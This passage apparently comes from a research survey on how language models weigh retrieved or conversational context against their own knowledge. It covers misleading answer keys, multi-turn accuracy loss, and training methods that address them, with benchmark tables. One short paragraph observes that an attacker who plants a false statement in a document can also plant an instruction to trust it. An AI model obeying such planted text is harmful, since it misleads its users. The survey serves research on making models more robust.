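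### Effects on general benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training leaves general abilities intact, and most of their results support this. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 33.4% to 38.0% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 76.9% to 77.8% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, is a possible exception. Paired training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 34.9% to 31.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance because the test has about 12,000 questions. Qwen3-4B scored 30.9% after training on only unanswerable examples and 35.7% after training on only answerable ones. Both Llama models also scored lowest after training on only unanswerable examples, though by smaller margins. One explanation is that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so more often when there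 is no document. The study doesn't report abstention rates on MMLU-Pro, which would test this explanation.

### When following the context is the mistake

None of this training data contained false passages, but paired training still made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to follow them. It gave the passage's answer to 47.0% of counterfactual ConFiQA questions, up from 29.6%. Learning to rely on true documents apparently also makes a model more likely to accept false ones, which is an objection to context-faithfulness training in general.

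Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, start from that risk. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 problems in four versions each. One problem asks which pack is the best value: 8 items for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The right choice is the 24-pack, at $1.50 per item. The versions differ only in what accompanies the question:

- Nothing.
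- A misleading context, in which a solutions document marks the 3-pack as correct.
- A correct context, in which the document marks the 24-pack.
- An irrelevant context, in which the entry for this question is missing.

The main measure, here called the flip rate, is the share of problems a model solves without added context but gets wrong when misleading context is added. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.8. Official-looking sources misled models most. GPT-5.5 flipped on 25.5% of problems when the false answer came from a retrieved document, but never when it was the user's stated belief.

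Training a model to ignore all context would lower its flip rate, and the model would do well on a test with only misleading contexts. Selective context preference optimization, or SCOPE (a different method from SCOPE-RL), is meant to avoid this through its choice of training pairs. The researchers collected problems on which the model followed a misleading context to a wrong answer. They paired each wrong response, as the rejected one, with a correct response from the same model, as the preferred one. They then used the same pair with all four versions of the prompt and trained the model with ordinary DPO, drawing a quarter of the examples from each version.

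The pairs penalize blind trust in the context, because the rejected response to the misleading prompt is one that follows it. They also penalize treating every suggested answer as wrong, because under the correct context the preferred response is the one the document supports. But they do not penalize a model for ignoring the context on problems it can solve alone, since the preferred response is the same in all four cases. The test results are therefore needed to determine whether the trained model still benefits from correct contexts.

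The table gives accuracy in percent under each version, then the flip rate. The SFT baseline uses the same prompts and preferred responses as SCOPE.

| Model and method | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
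| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

Training only on misleading contexts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with a correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%. This was below its 70.9% accuracy with no context, so showing the model the right answer made it less likely to give that answer. Every suggested answer in its training data had been wrong, so it could do well by avoiding whatever the context suggested. Models learn the same kind of shortcut from mismatched datasets. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with a correct context fell by only 2.7 points.

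After SCOPE, Llama-3.2-3B scored eight points higher with a correct context than without one, about the same benefit as before training, so it had not learned to ignore its context. Its flip rate fell by about a third, although Sun and colleagues say SCOPE roughly halves the rate in both model families. A one-paragraph warning that the context may be unreliable came within two points of SCOPE's flip rate in both models and required no training. SCOPE's advantage over the warning is mostly in the other columns, where it is up to three points ahead. Each result comes from a single training run.

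The ablations, all on Qwen3-4B, suggest that matching the pairs matters more than including any one type of context. Replacing matched pairs with unmatched ones raised the flip rate from 16.3% to 23.6%. Leaving out any one of the no-context, correct or irrelevant examples changed the flip rate by less than a point and lowered accuracy under the other conditions by one or two points. The large loss occurred in Llama, which these ablations didn't test, so they can't show which examples prevented it.

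Transfer to other tests was uneven. On grade-school mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added, SCOPE raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 80.7% to 90.7%, but misleading-only DPO reached 90.0%. On another test, learning to resist false answer keys barely changed how often the models echoed a user's mistaken belief. The rate stayed at 18.0% in Qwen and fell from 14.3% to 14.0% in Llama.

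### Opposite targets for the same kind of text

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 training samples, made by replacing names in SQuAD and TriviaQA passages, that are intended to teach a model to prefer the altered text to its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models fall back on memory when retrieved text is misleading, and reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods in counterfactual scenarios. A high score on counterfactual passages can therefore mean that a model followed them or that it resisted them, depending on the paper.

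SCOPE and Context-DPO conflict less than they appear to. In the shopping problem, the prices are in the prompt and the false answer key contradicts them, so a model that works out $1.50 per item is following the rest of its context. But in another MIST problem, about how water rises through a plant, a teaching assistant's handout supports the wrong mechanism and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. The model can reject the handout only by relying on its own knowledge. SCOPE rewards rejecting the handout, while Context-DPO would reward following it.

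Sun and colleagues distinguish the two aims by describing their misleading text as an answer-like cue within a reasoning problem rather than a rival source of knowledge. That description is reasonable for an answer key but fits less well when the cue is a sentence from a retrieved document. A context-faithful model is supposed to use such sentences, and it can't tell from the text alone whether the user wants it to use or ignore them.

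### What tells a model which source to use

The task often determines whether a model should rely on its context or its prior knowledge. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. If the user asks for its main argument, the model should rely on the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model should draw on its prior knowledge of the issue, because the article may present misleading claims as established fact.

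Developers can also state the choice outright. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models the same 100 questions with the same false sentences and changed only the instruction. Told to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they still followed it at these rates:

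| Model | Followed the false sentence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

Some of the remaining errors probably come from gaps in the models' knowledge, since they had answered only 40 to 62% of a larger set of such questions correctly when given no document.

Longer and more plausible passages are harder for models to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's own answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that answer implausibly and 33.7% when it did so plausibly. Real sources disagree on these questions, so the passage's answer was often defensible, but using it still broke the instruction. The study also found that repeating the context or asking for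 a rationale increased reliance on the passage, which helped on tasks that required the passage and hurt on tasks that required memory.

If instructions alone are not enough, training can pair them the way PFaithBench pairs contexts. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, presenting each false passage under both instructions so that the model could not succeed by always trusting or always distrusting the context. The skill carried over fairly well to questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, but much less well to arithmetic in which the context redefined a number, for example by stating that 5 = 9.

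If a developer can't tell in advance whether a document is reliable, the model has to choose between the document and its own answer. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) tests two ways of making this choice. GPT-4o did better when it reasoned about which to use, while Llama-3-8B did better with a fixed rule based on confidence scores. The paper also proposes a form of DPO that trains the reasoning directly.

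Instructions create their own security problem, because an attacker who can plant a false statement in a document can also plant an instruction to trust it. Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers write a system prompt telling the model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge, but has not tested this against deliberate attacks.

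## Training models to keep information over long inputs and conversations

Most of the training experiments so far give a model one prompt and grade one response. In a conversation, users often supply facts a few at a time, and each of the model's replies becomes part of the context for the next. A wrong guess in an early reply can therefore mislead the model later, much as a false sentence in a document can.

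### The same task in one prompt and in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built a controlled test of this. They took tasks that fit in one prompt and split each into short pieces called shards, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. One task comes from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Turn | What the user reveals | What follows so far |
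|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight | Nothing yet |
| 2 | His opponent is his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing yet |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if nothing else matters |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answers "three hours" at turn 4 has to withdraw that answer at turn 5.

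GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It chooses which shard to reveal next, rewords it to fit the conversation, and stops when the tested model answers correctly or the shards run out. For comparison, the tested model also gets the original task in one prompt and, separately, all the shards as a bulleted list in one prompt. Results on the list show whether splitting the task lost any information.

The researchers ran 600 tasks of six kinds (Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, table captions and summaries) on 15 models, ten times each. When the shards arrived over several turns, scores fell by a relative 39% on average, though the loss varied widely between tasks. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains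 little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task over just two turns made results much less reliable.

These scores measure task accuracy, not how often a model contradicts the conversation. A model scores zero at turn 5 whether it ignores the user and still answers "three hours" or makes an arithmetic error and divides 60 by 12 to get six. Counting contradictions would also take care, because the correct answer at turn 5 has to contradict the model's own reply at turn 4. The training studies below mainly report task accuracy, sometimes with an abstention rate, so their gains are only indirect evidence that models contradict earlier turns less often.

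### Lost ability or unreliable results

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten runs of each task. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Moving from one prompt to several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%.

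Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs when it gets one prompt but in only six when it gets the shards. Its average falls from 100 to 60, its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On a task with only right and wrong answers, aptitude would stay at 100 even if just two of the ten runs succeeded (with the usual way of calculating percentiles). A small loss of aptitude therefore shows only that models can still sometimes do the task. Even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap between good and bad runs was still around 30 points.

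Another of their experiments suggests that the earlier conversation hurts performance even when the model has all the facts. They added a last turn that restated every shard. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it got the shards as a list with no conversation before them.

### Newer models

Newer models show a smaller loss, but it has not disappeared. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new loss is measured against results with the bulleted list. The original loss would have been about 36% by that measure, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

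Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published results for five models in September 2026. They report absolute gaps between one prompt and several turns, averaged over the six tasks:

| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the 39%, which is a relative loss. The scoring also differs, since this study grades only the final reply, while the original accepts a correct answer at any turn. The original results give GPT-4o a gap of about 28 points, which shows how much such details matter. It is safer to compare models within the new study, where GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with one prompt but not the smallest gap.

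Giving the model a search tool does not remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a loss with every retrieval method tested. The loss occurs partly because splitting a question changes what the search finds.

### How a model's own replies affect it

To test whether a model's earlier replies make its final answer worse, Li, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer, and scores rose by an average of 2.7 points across nearly 3,000 conversations. Filler as long as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter history.

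The average effect was small, but some effects were large in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tool calls and lowered them by 13.3 on code, presumably because an early draft of a function is often worth building on. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 14.9 points. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since only 43 of the 60 highly influential single-reply edits that the researchers repeated had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

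Deleting the model's earlier replies helped more consistently in a smaller model. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's earlier replies from recorded conversations and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls, from 60.2% to 78.0% on GSM8K, and by about five points each on database queries and code.

Deleting old replies in every conversation sometimes throws away useful work, as the results on code show. Other remedies keep the history and change how the prompt presents it. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) scores each user message for relevance and shows the scores to the model before it answers. This raised average performance for all three models and all three tasks tested, without training. Training aims instead to make the model write better replies or depend less on bad ones.

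### Rewarding a model for waiting

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to wait before answering partway through a conversation. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards the model for declining to answer when information is missing. The method uses GRPO, and the model generates its side of a whole conversation in each training run, so it has to work from its own earlier replies.

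Some training conversations stop before the user has revealed every shard. In those, the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise. In complete conversations, it earns 1 point for a correct last answer. A conversation cut off after the fourth snowball message looks the same to the model as the fourth turn of a complete one, so learning to abstain in cut-off conversations should also stop it from guessing early in complete ones.

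Early in training, the model rarely reaches a correct answer in long conversations, so there is little to reinforce. The researchers therefore start with complete problems in a single prompt and record the average reward. They then move to problems split into two shards, and add another shard whenever the reward reaches 80% of that first average, up to five shards. A model that averaged 0.70 on single prompts would move on each time it reached 0.56.

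The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems, then tested the models on both kinds of task and on two others not in the training data. The table gives their percentage accuracy over several turns, before and after training.

| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.4 → 60.0 | 72.8 → 82.2 | 59.8 → 79.2 |
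| Code | 15.0 → 22.9 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 31.0 → 41.2 |
| Database queries (not trained) | 38.8 → 41.1 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 38.5 → 65.4 |
| Tool calls (not trained) | 40.2 → 41.3 | 48.5 → 52.3 | 35.0 → 49.3 |

The two larger models improved on the untrained tasks, which is good evidence that they learned something about conversations in general, not just school mathematics. The smallest model barely improved on them. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained in 73.4% of incomplete conversations, up from 33.5%. It still answered without enough information in about one in four, which PFaithBench calls over-answering. SFT on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed how much of its single-prompt performance Qwen3-8B kept over several turns.

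The share of incomplete conversations in training matters a great deal. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent, where the middle column is accuracy over several turns as a share of accuracy with the bulleted list:

| Incomplete conversations in training | Performance kept | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
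| 20 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Rewarding only correct answers lowered abstention from 23.0% to 17.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such rewards cause over-answering but did not compare the same model before and after training. This experiment did, and the drop is in the direction they predicted, though it is modest and comes from one small model.

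An even split was the worst setting here, although it worked best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The rewards probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave an abstention fewer points than a wrong answer when the evidence was present, whereas here the two score the same. A model that always abstains therefore earns a reward equal to the share of incomplete conversations. A model that always answers, with Qwen3-1.7B's original 44.4% accuracy on mathematics, earns 0.444 times the share of complete conversations. Always abstaining earns more once incomplete conversations exceed about 31%, which is roughly where the model's performance began to collapse.

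The evidence for the gradual increase in length is weaker. The model kept 63.2% of its performance when it trained on conversations of random length from the start, compared with 71.9% under the default schedule. But when it needed to reach only 60% of the first average to move on, it kept 40.9%, far less than with no schedule and less than the untrained model. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model passed through the levels too fast to learn. That doesn't explain why skipping the levels gave a better result, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

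### Learning from the single-prompt version of the same model

A model that can solve a task from one prompt already has the ability it needs to solve it when the details arrive over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) therefore uses the model as its own teacher. SFT first trains the model to ask for missing details at intermediate turns and answer at the last one. The target for the last turn is a correct answer that the same model wrote when given all the details in one bulleted list.

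SFT alone left the model too hesitant to answer, so a second stage trains the last turn more closely. The original model, as teacher, reads the bulleted list and writes an answer. The student reads the conversation, including the replies it wrote itself, and both versions assign probabilities to every next token of the teacher's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

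loss = average over answer tokens of [ ½ KL(teacher ‖ m) + ½ KL(student ‖ m) ]

where m is the average of the two sets of probabilities and KL is the measure of difference between probabilities that Gupta and Gupta used for steering. Say the teacher gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while the student, which guessed three hours earlier, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss for that token is about 0.205. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.010. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, but this method gives the model information about every token.

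The researchers trained five models on split-up GSM8K problems and tested them on about 100 others. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Bulleted list, before | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | Share of single-prompt score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93 |
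| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92 |

In the smallest model, this came with a drop from 60.2% to 52.6% on the bulleted list itself, while the larger models lost at most 4.4 points on single prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, SFT alone raised multi-turn accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the teacher raised it to 60.0% when the conversations contained prewritten replies and to 71.7% when they contained the student's own, so the student benefited from practice with its own replies. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the larger Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead lowered its score to 30.7%.

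The 92 to 100% range applies only to mathematics. For database queries and tool calls, Chen, Wu and Leskovec added a short round of SFT on 45 to 201 examples of the new task. Llama-3.1-8B then rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls. Some of the gain came from learning the required format. Phi-4's score on tool calls over several turns rose to 89.0%, above its earlier 67.3% with the bulleted list, because the checker had rejected many correct calls for their format.

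### Learning from a cleaned history

MAIGO also uses a model as its own teacher, but it trains the intermediate replies directly. At an intermediate turn, the student replies after reading the whole conversation so far, while the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, reads only the user's messages. Training moves the student's probabilities for its reply towards the teacher's. For example, if the student invented a melting rate at turn 2, the teacher doesn't see it at turn 3, so the student learns to reply as if the rate weren't in the conversation.

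At the last turn, the teacher also gets a restatement of the whole task. The method gives less weight to intermediate replies that differ greatly from the teacher's, and it uses a fifth of the updates for ordinary single prompts to protect the model's existing abilities. It doesn't need a checker to mark answers. But it doesn't reward the model for waiting, and a teacher that has read the first four snowball messages might well answer "three hours" too.

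Zheng and colleagues compared MAIGO with other training methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving each method the same amount of training. RLSTA is a version of GRPO that uses the model's behaviour on single prompts as a guide. The table shows percentage accuracy over several turns.

| Training | Mathematics | Tool calls | Database queries | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 |
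| SFT | 72.1 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 21.5 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 55.2 |
| RLSTA | 77.0 | 24.5 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 57.6 |
| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 |

More than half of MAIGO's average gain comes from tool calls, the task on which deleting the old replies had also helped most. The average on single prompts fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 78.6%. Without training on intermediate replies, the multi-turn average was 61.6%, so training on the last turn alone produces about two thirds of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B improved by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 66.1%.

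The main experiments trained a separate add-on for each task and tested it on the same kind of task, so they don't show transfer between tasks. One add-on trained on all four tasks averaged 68.3%, which shows that a single model can learn them all.

Published scores are not a reliable way to rank these methods, because the studies differ in their test problems, simulated users and scoring. On split-up GSM8K problems, untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.4% in the original study, 44.7% in *Found in Conversation* and 61.3% in *MAIGO*. These differences are as large as many of the gains from training.

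### Keeping a short memory

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to summarize the conversation as it goes. At each turn, the model reads the question, its current notes and the new shard, then rewrites the notes in at most 256 tokens. At the end, it sees only the question and the notes. After four snowball messages, useful notes might be "makes 20 an hour, needs 60". If the model then fails to note that snowballs melt, it can't recover that fact later.

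The training uses a variant of GRPO and builds on MemAgent, an earlier method that trained a model to compress a long document piece by piece. A program checks the final answer, and every rewrite of the notes receives the resulting reward. The model gets no guidance on what good notes look like, and the program does not check them. Notes that omit a condition, or add one the user never stated, lower the reward only if the answer is wrong. The study therefore measures whether the notes are good enough to answer one question, not whether they are an accurate summary. A direct test of accuracy would count how many of the user's facts the notes preserve and how many claims they add.

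Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were trained only on GSM8K problems split into parts. With notes, the smaller model's score rose from 19.9% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 55.0% on the harder problems of MATH500. The larger model's score rose from 37.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K and from 26.0% to 63.8% on the MATH500 problems.

Part of the larger model's gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit. It normally writes long reasoning, but the researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 512, the untrained model scored only 5.0% on MATH500, so the limit clearly affects the score. The test is also easier than the original in one respect, because the model sees the question again at every turn and can use it to find the relevant information.

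The gains extended to long documents, which the researchers fed to the 4-billion-parameter model in 10 to 14 pieces. Its average F1 on five sets of questions rose from 41.7% to 54.9%. Mixing irrelevant Wikipedia passages into the training raised the average further, to 59.6%, but slightly lowered the model's score on GSM8K. Learning to discard irrelevant text seems to help more with documents than with short problems in which every shard matters.

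Luo and colleagues also trained copies of the models to read the full history, then tested both kinds of model on the full history, without notes. Surprisingly, the models trained with notes scored 15.2 to 35.6 points higher on the two mathematics sets, so the benefit does not depend on having a shorter prompt. Luo and colleagues think that learning to compress information makes a model better at combining it, but they tested only two Qwen models, and the experiment doesn't show what changed inside them.

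### Finding the evidence in a long document

A long document can cause a similar problem even without a conversation, because the model has to find a few relevant passages among many. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) describes rewards for the final answer as limited guidance for finding these passages. LongRLVR, a method by Chen, Shieh and Bing, adds a reward for finding the evidence.

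The earlier example, in which an answer needs four passages and the model selects each with probability p = 0.2, also shows how large the difference in training signal can be. The push towards selecting one passage is

p(1 − p) · (expected reward with the passage − expected reward without it)

When the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, selecting the passage changes the reward only in the 0.8% of cases where the model has also selected the other three, so the push toward selecting it is 0.16 × 0.008 = 0.00128. If the model instead earned a quarter of a point for each relevant passage it selected, the push would be 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, about 31 times as strong.

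Such a simple reward would encourage the model to select everything. LongRLVR therefore has the model list the passages it will use before it answers, and scores the list with F, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to finding relevant passages than to avoiding irrelevant ones. If four of a document's 64 passages are relevant, a list with three of them and one irrelevant passage scores 0.75, while a list of all 64 scores 0.25.

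A correct answer receives a total reward of 1 + F, and a wrong answer receives 0.1 · F. Even this small reward gives GRPO a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences between the lists into advantages of normal size.

Chen, Shieh and Bing trained three models on 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and code. Another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the questions and marked the relevant passages. Each table cell gives percent accuracy first on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about realistic long documents, and then on LongReason, a synthetic reasoning test.

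| Model | Untrained | SFT | Answer reward only | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 / 49.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 | 32.4 / 49.6 | 36.2 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 / 66.5 | 33.2 / 67.4 | 32.4 / 69.3 | 38.6 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 / 73.6 | 39.6 / 71.2 | 39.8 / 72.3 | 46.5 / 78.4 |

The answer reward alone changed these scores by less than three points in either direction. Adding the evidence reward raised all of them by four to thirteen points over the untrained models. The training documents had at most 64,000 tokens, but the gains held at twice that length. On RULER-QA with 128,000 tokens, the 14B model improved from 64.4% to 83.5%.

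The model needs both rewards. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-1M only for its lists, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first but later declined. Checking the lists also tests how a model uses its context more directly than checking its answers does, though a model could list the right passages and still answer from memory.

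## Studies of code that conflicts with its repository

When a model writes code for an existing project, its context can include the request, other files from the project's repository and the documentation of any libraries it uses. Suppose a model is working on an online shop and its prompt contains this helper function:

```python
def format_price(cents, *, currency):
    """Return a price as text, such as '€12.50'."""
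```

The prompt also includes a notice that the shop's database library has replaced `load_order` with `fetch_order`. The user asks for a function that looks up an order and returns its total as text. The model could go wrong in at least four ways:

| The model writes | Conflict |
|---|---|
| `format_amount(order.total)` | The project defines no such function |
| `format_price(order.total, "EUR")` | The signature requires `currency="EUR"` |
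| `f"€{order.total / 100:.2f}"` | The code repeats what the helper already does |
| `load_order(order_id)` | The library has replaced this function |

The third line runs and gives the right answer. It doesn't contradict the prompt unless the instructions call for reuse, but it doesn't use a relevant part of the context. If the shop later changes how it displays prices, someone has to find and change the second copy too.

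Some coding errors do not conflict with the context. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) compares a syntax error to a grammatical mistake, which breaks the rules of the language rather than contradicting a library or the user's material. But Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that unfounded code and ordinary mistakes are hard to tell apart because both appear as wrong output.

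A model can also wrongly call `format_amount` instead of `format_price` for two reasons. The prompt may not have included `format_price`, so the model had to guess the name. Developers can address this by supplying the missing file or by training the model to look for it. If the prompt did include `format_price`, the model failed to use its context, which calls for training it to rely on what it has already read.

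### Sorting errors by hand

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified errors in code that six models wrote for CoderEval, a set of 230 Python tasks from real repositories. Their paper, *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, appeared at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2025. The models, all now long out of date, were GPT-3.5-Turbo, CodeGen-350M, PanGu-α-2.6B, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, CodeLlama-7B and StarCoder2-7B. Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and annotators compared them with the original code.

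| Class | Subtype | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements (43.5%) | Functional | 36.7% | Ignoring the time zone the task specifies |
| | Non-functional | 6.9% | Reading a file with `yaml.load` instead of the safer `safe_load` |
| Factual knowledge (31.9%) | Background | 8.8% | Creating the wrong files for a storage standard |
| | Library | 2.7% | Misusing a framework for asynchronous code |
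| | API (a library's functions and parameters) | 20.4% | Giving `datetime.timedelta` a `year` parameter, which it lacks |
| Project context (24.6%) | Environment | 0.9% | Importing a package that isn't installed |
| | Dependency | 11.3% | Calling `generate_default_schema`, when the project's function is `generate_default_observer_schema_dict` |
| | Non-code resource | 12.4% | Opening a file at a path that doesn't exist |

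*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes other ways to classify such errors, including one based on what goes wrong when the code runs.

The clearest contradictions of context are among the task-requirement errors. The time zone, for example, was part of the task description. However, that class also includes failures to solve a hard problem and breaches of security standards that the prompt never mentioned. The project-context errors are less clear cases, because the models had received only each function's signature and description. PanGu-α couldn't have known the name of the schema function, so its error was a guess rather than a failure to use context.

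Zhang and colleagues suspect four causes: flawed training data, poor understanding of the request, missing or outdated knowledge, and lack of awareness of the repository. They inferred these from the examples and did not test each cause. They also tested a remedy by adding ten snippets from the repository to each prompt. The share of solutions that passed the tests rose for all six models, but never by much more than three percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 10.4% to 12.6% and CodeLlama from 2.2% to 5.2%. A program chose the snippets by counting shared words, so it may often have missed the code the model needed.

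In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), two models passed significantly more function-level tests when they had related code from the project. But added context also brings constraints that a model's code can conflict with. When the coding tools Claude Code and Codex started from a repository skeleton instead of an empty workspace, they passed more tests, but fewer of their repositories built successfully. The skeleton required their code to fit a fixed set of directories, interfaces and dependencies.

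### Faults in program repair

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix 832 bugs from Defects4J, a benchmark of Java projects. The models received the functions that the developers had changed to fix each bug, along with some tests, but not the rest of the repository. Annotators examined 812 of the resulting patches and found faults in 590.

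The researchers link three kinds of fault to weak grounding in the project: references to things that don't exist (65 patches), incorrect use of an API (15) and missing imports or dependencies (11). Together these account for 91 of the 590 faulty patches, or 15.4%. Models more often changed the wrong part of the program (45.9%) or chose the wrong kind of fix (18.5%).

Weak grounding was more common when the models wrote new tests. It accounted for 52 of the 185 faults in those tests (28.1%), including declarations that clashed with existing ones and uses of features that the project's version of the testing framework lacked. This figure is less certain because, before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed less often about the models' intermediate work (kappa 0.49) than about the patches (0.82).

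Many of the invented names also came from missing context. In one case, the developers' fix used a new variable, `removeGlobals`, which they had added outside the functions supplied to the model. The model wrote `removeGlobal`, which didn't exist. Training it to follow its context more closely would not have helped, because the context didn't include `removeGlobals`.

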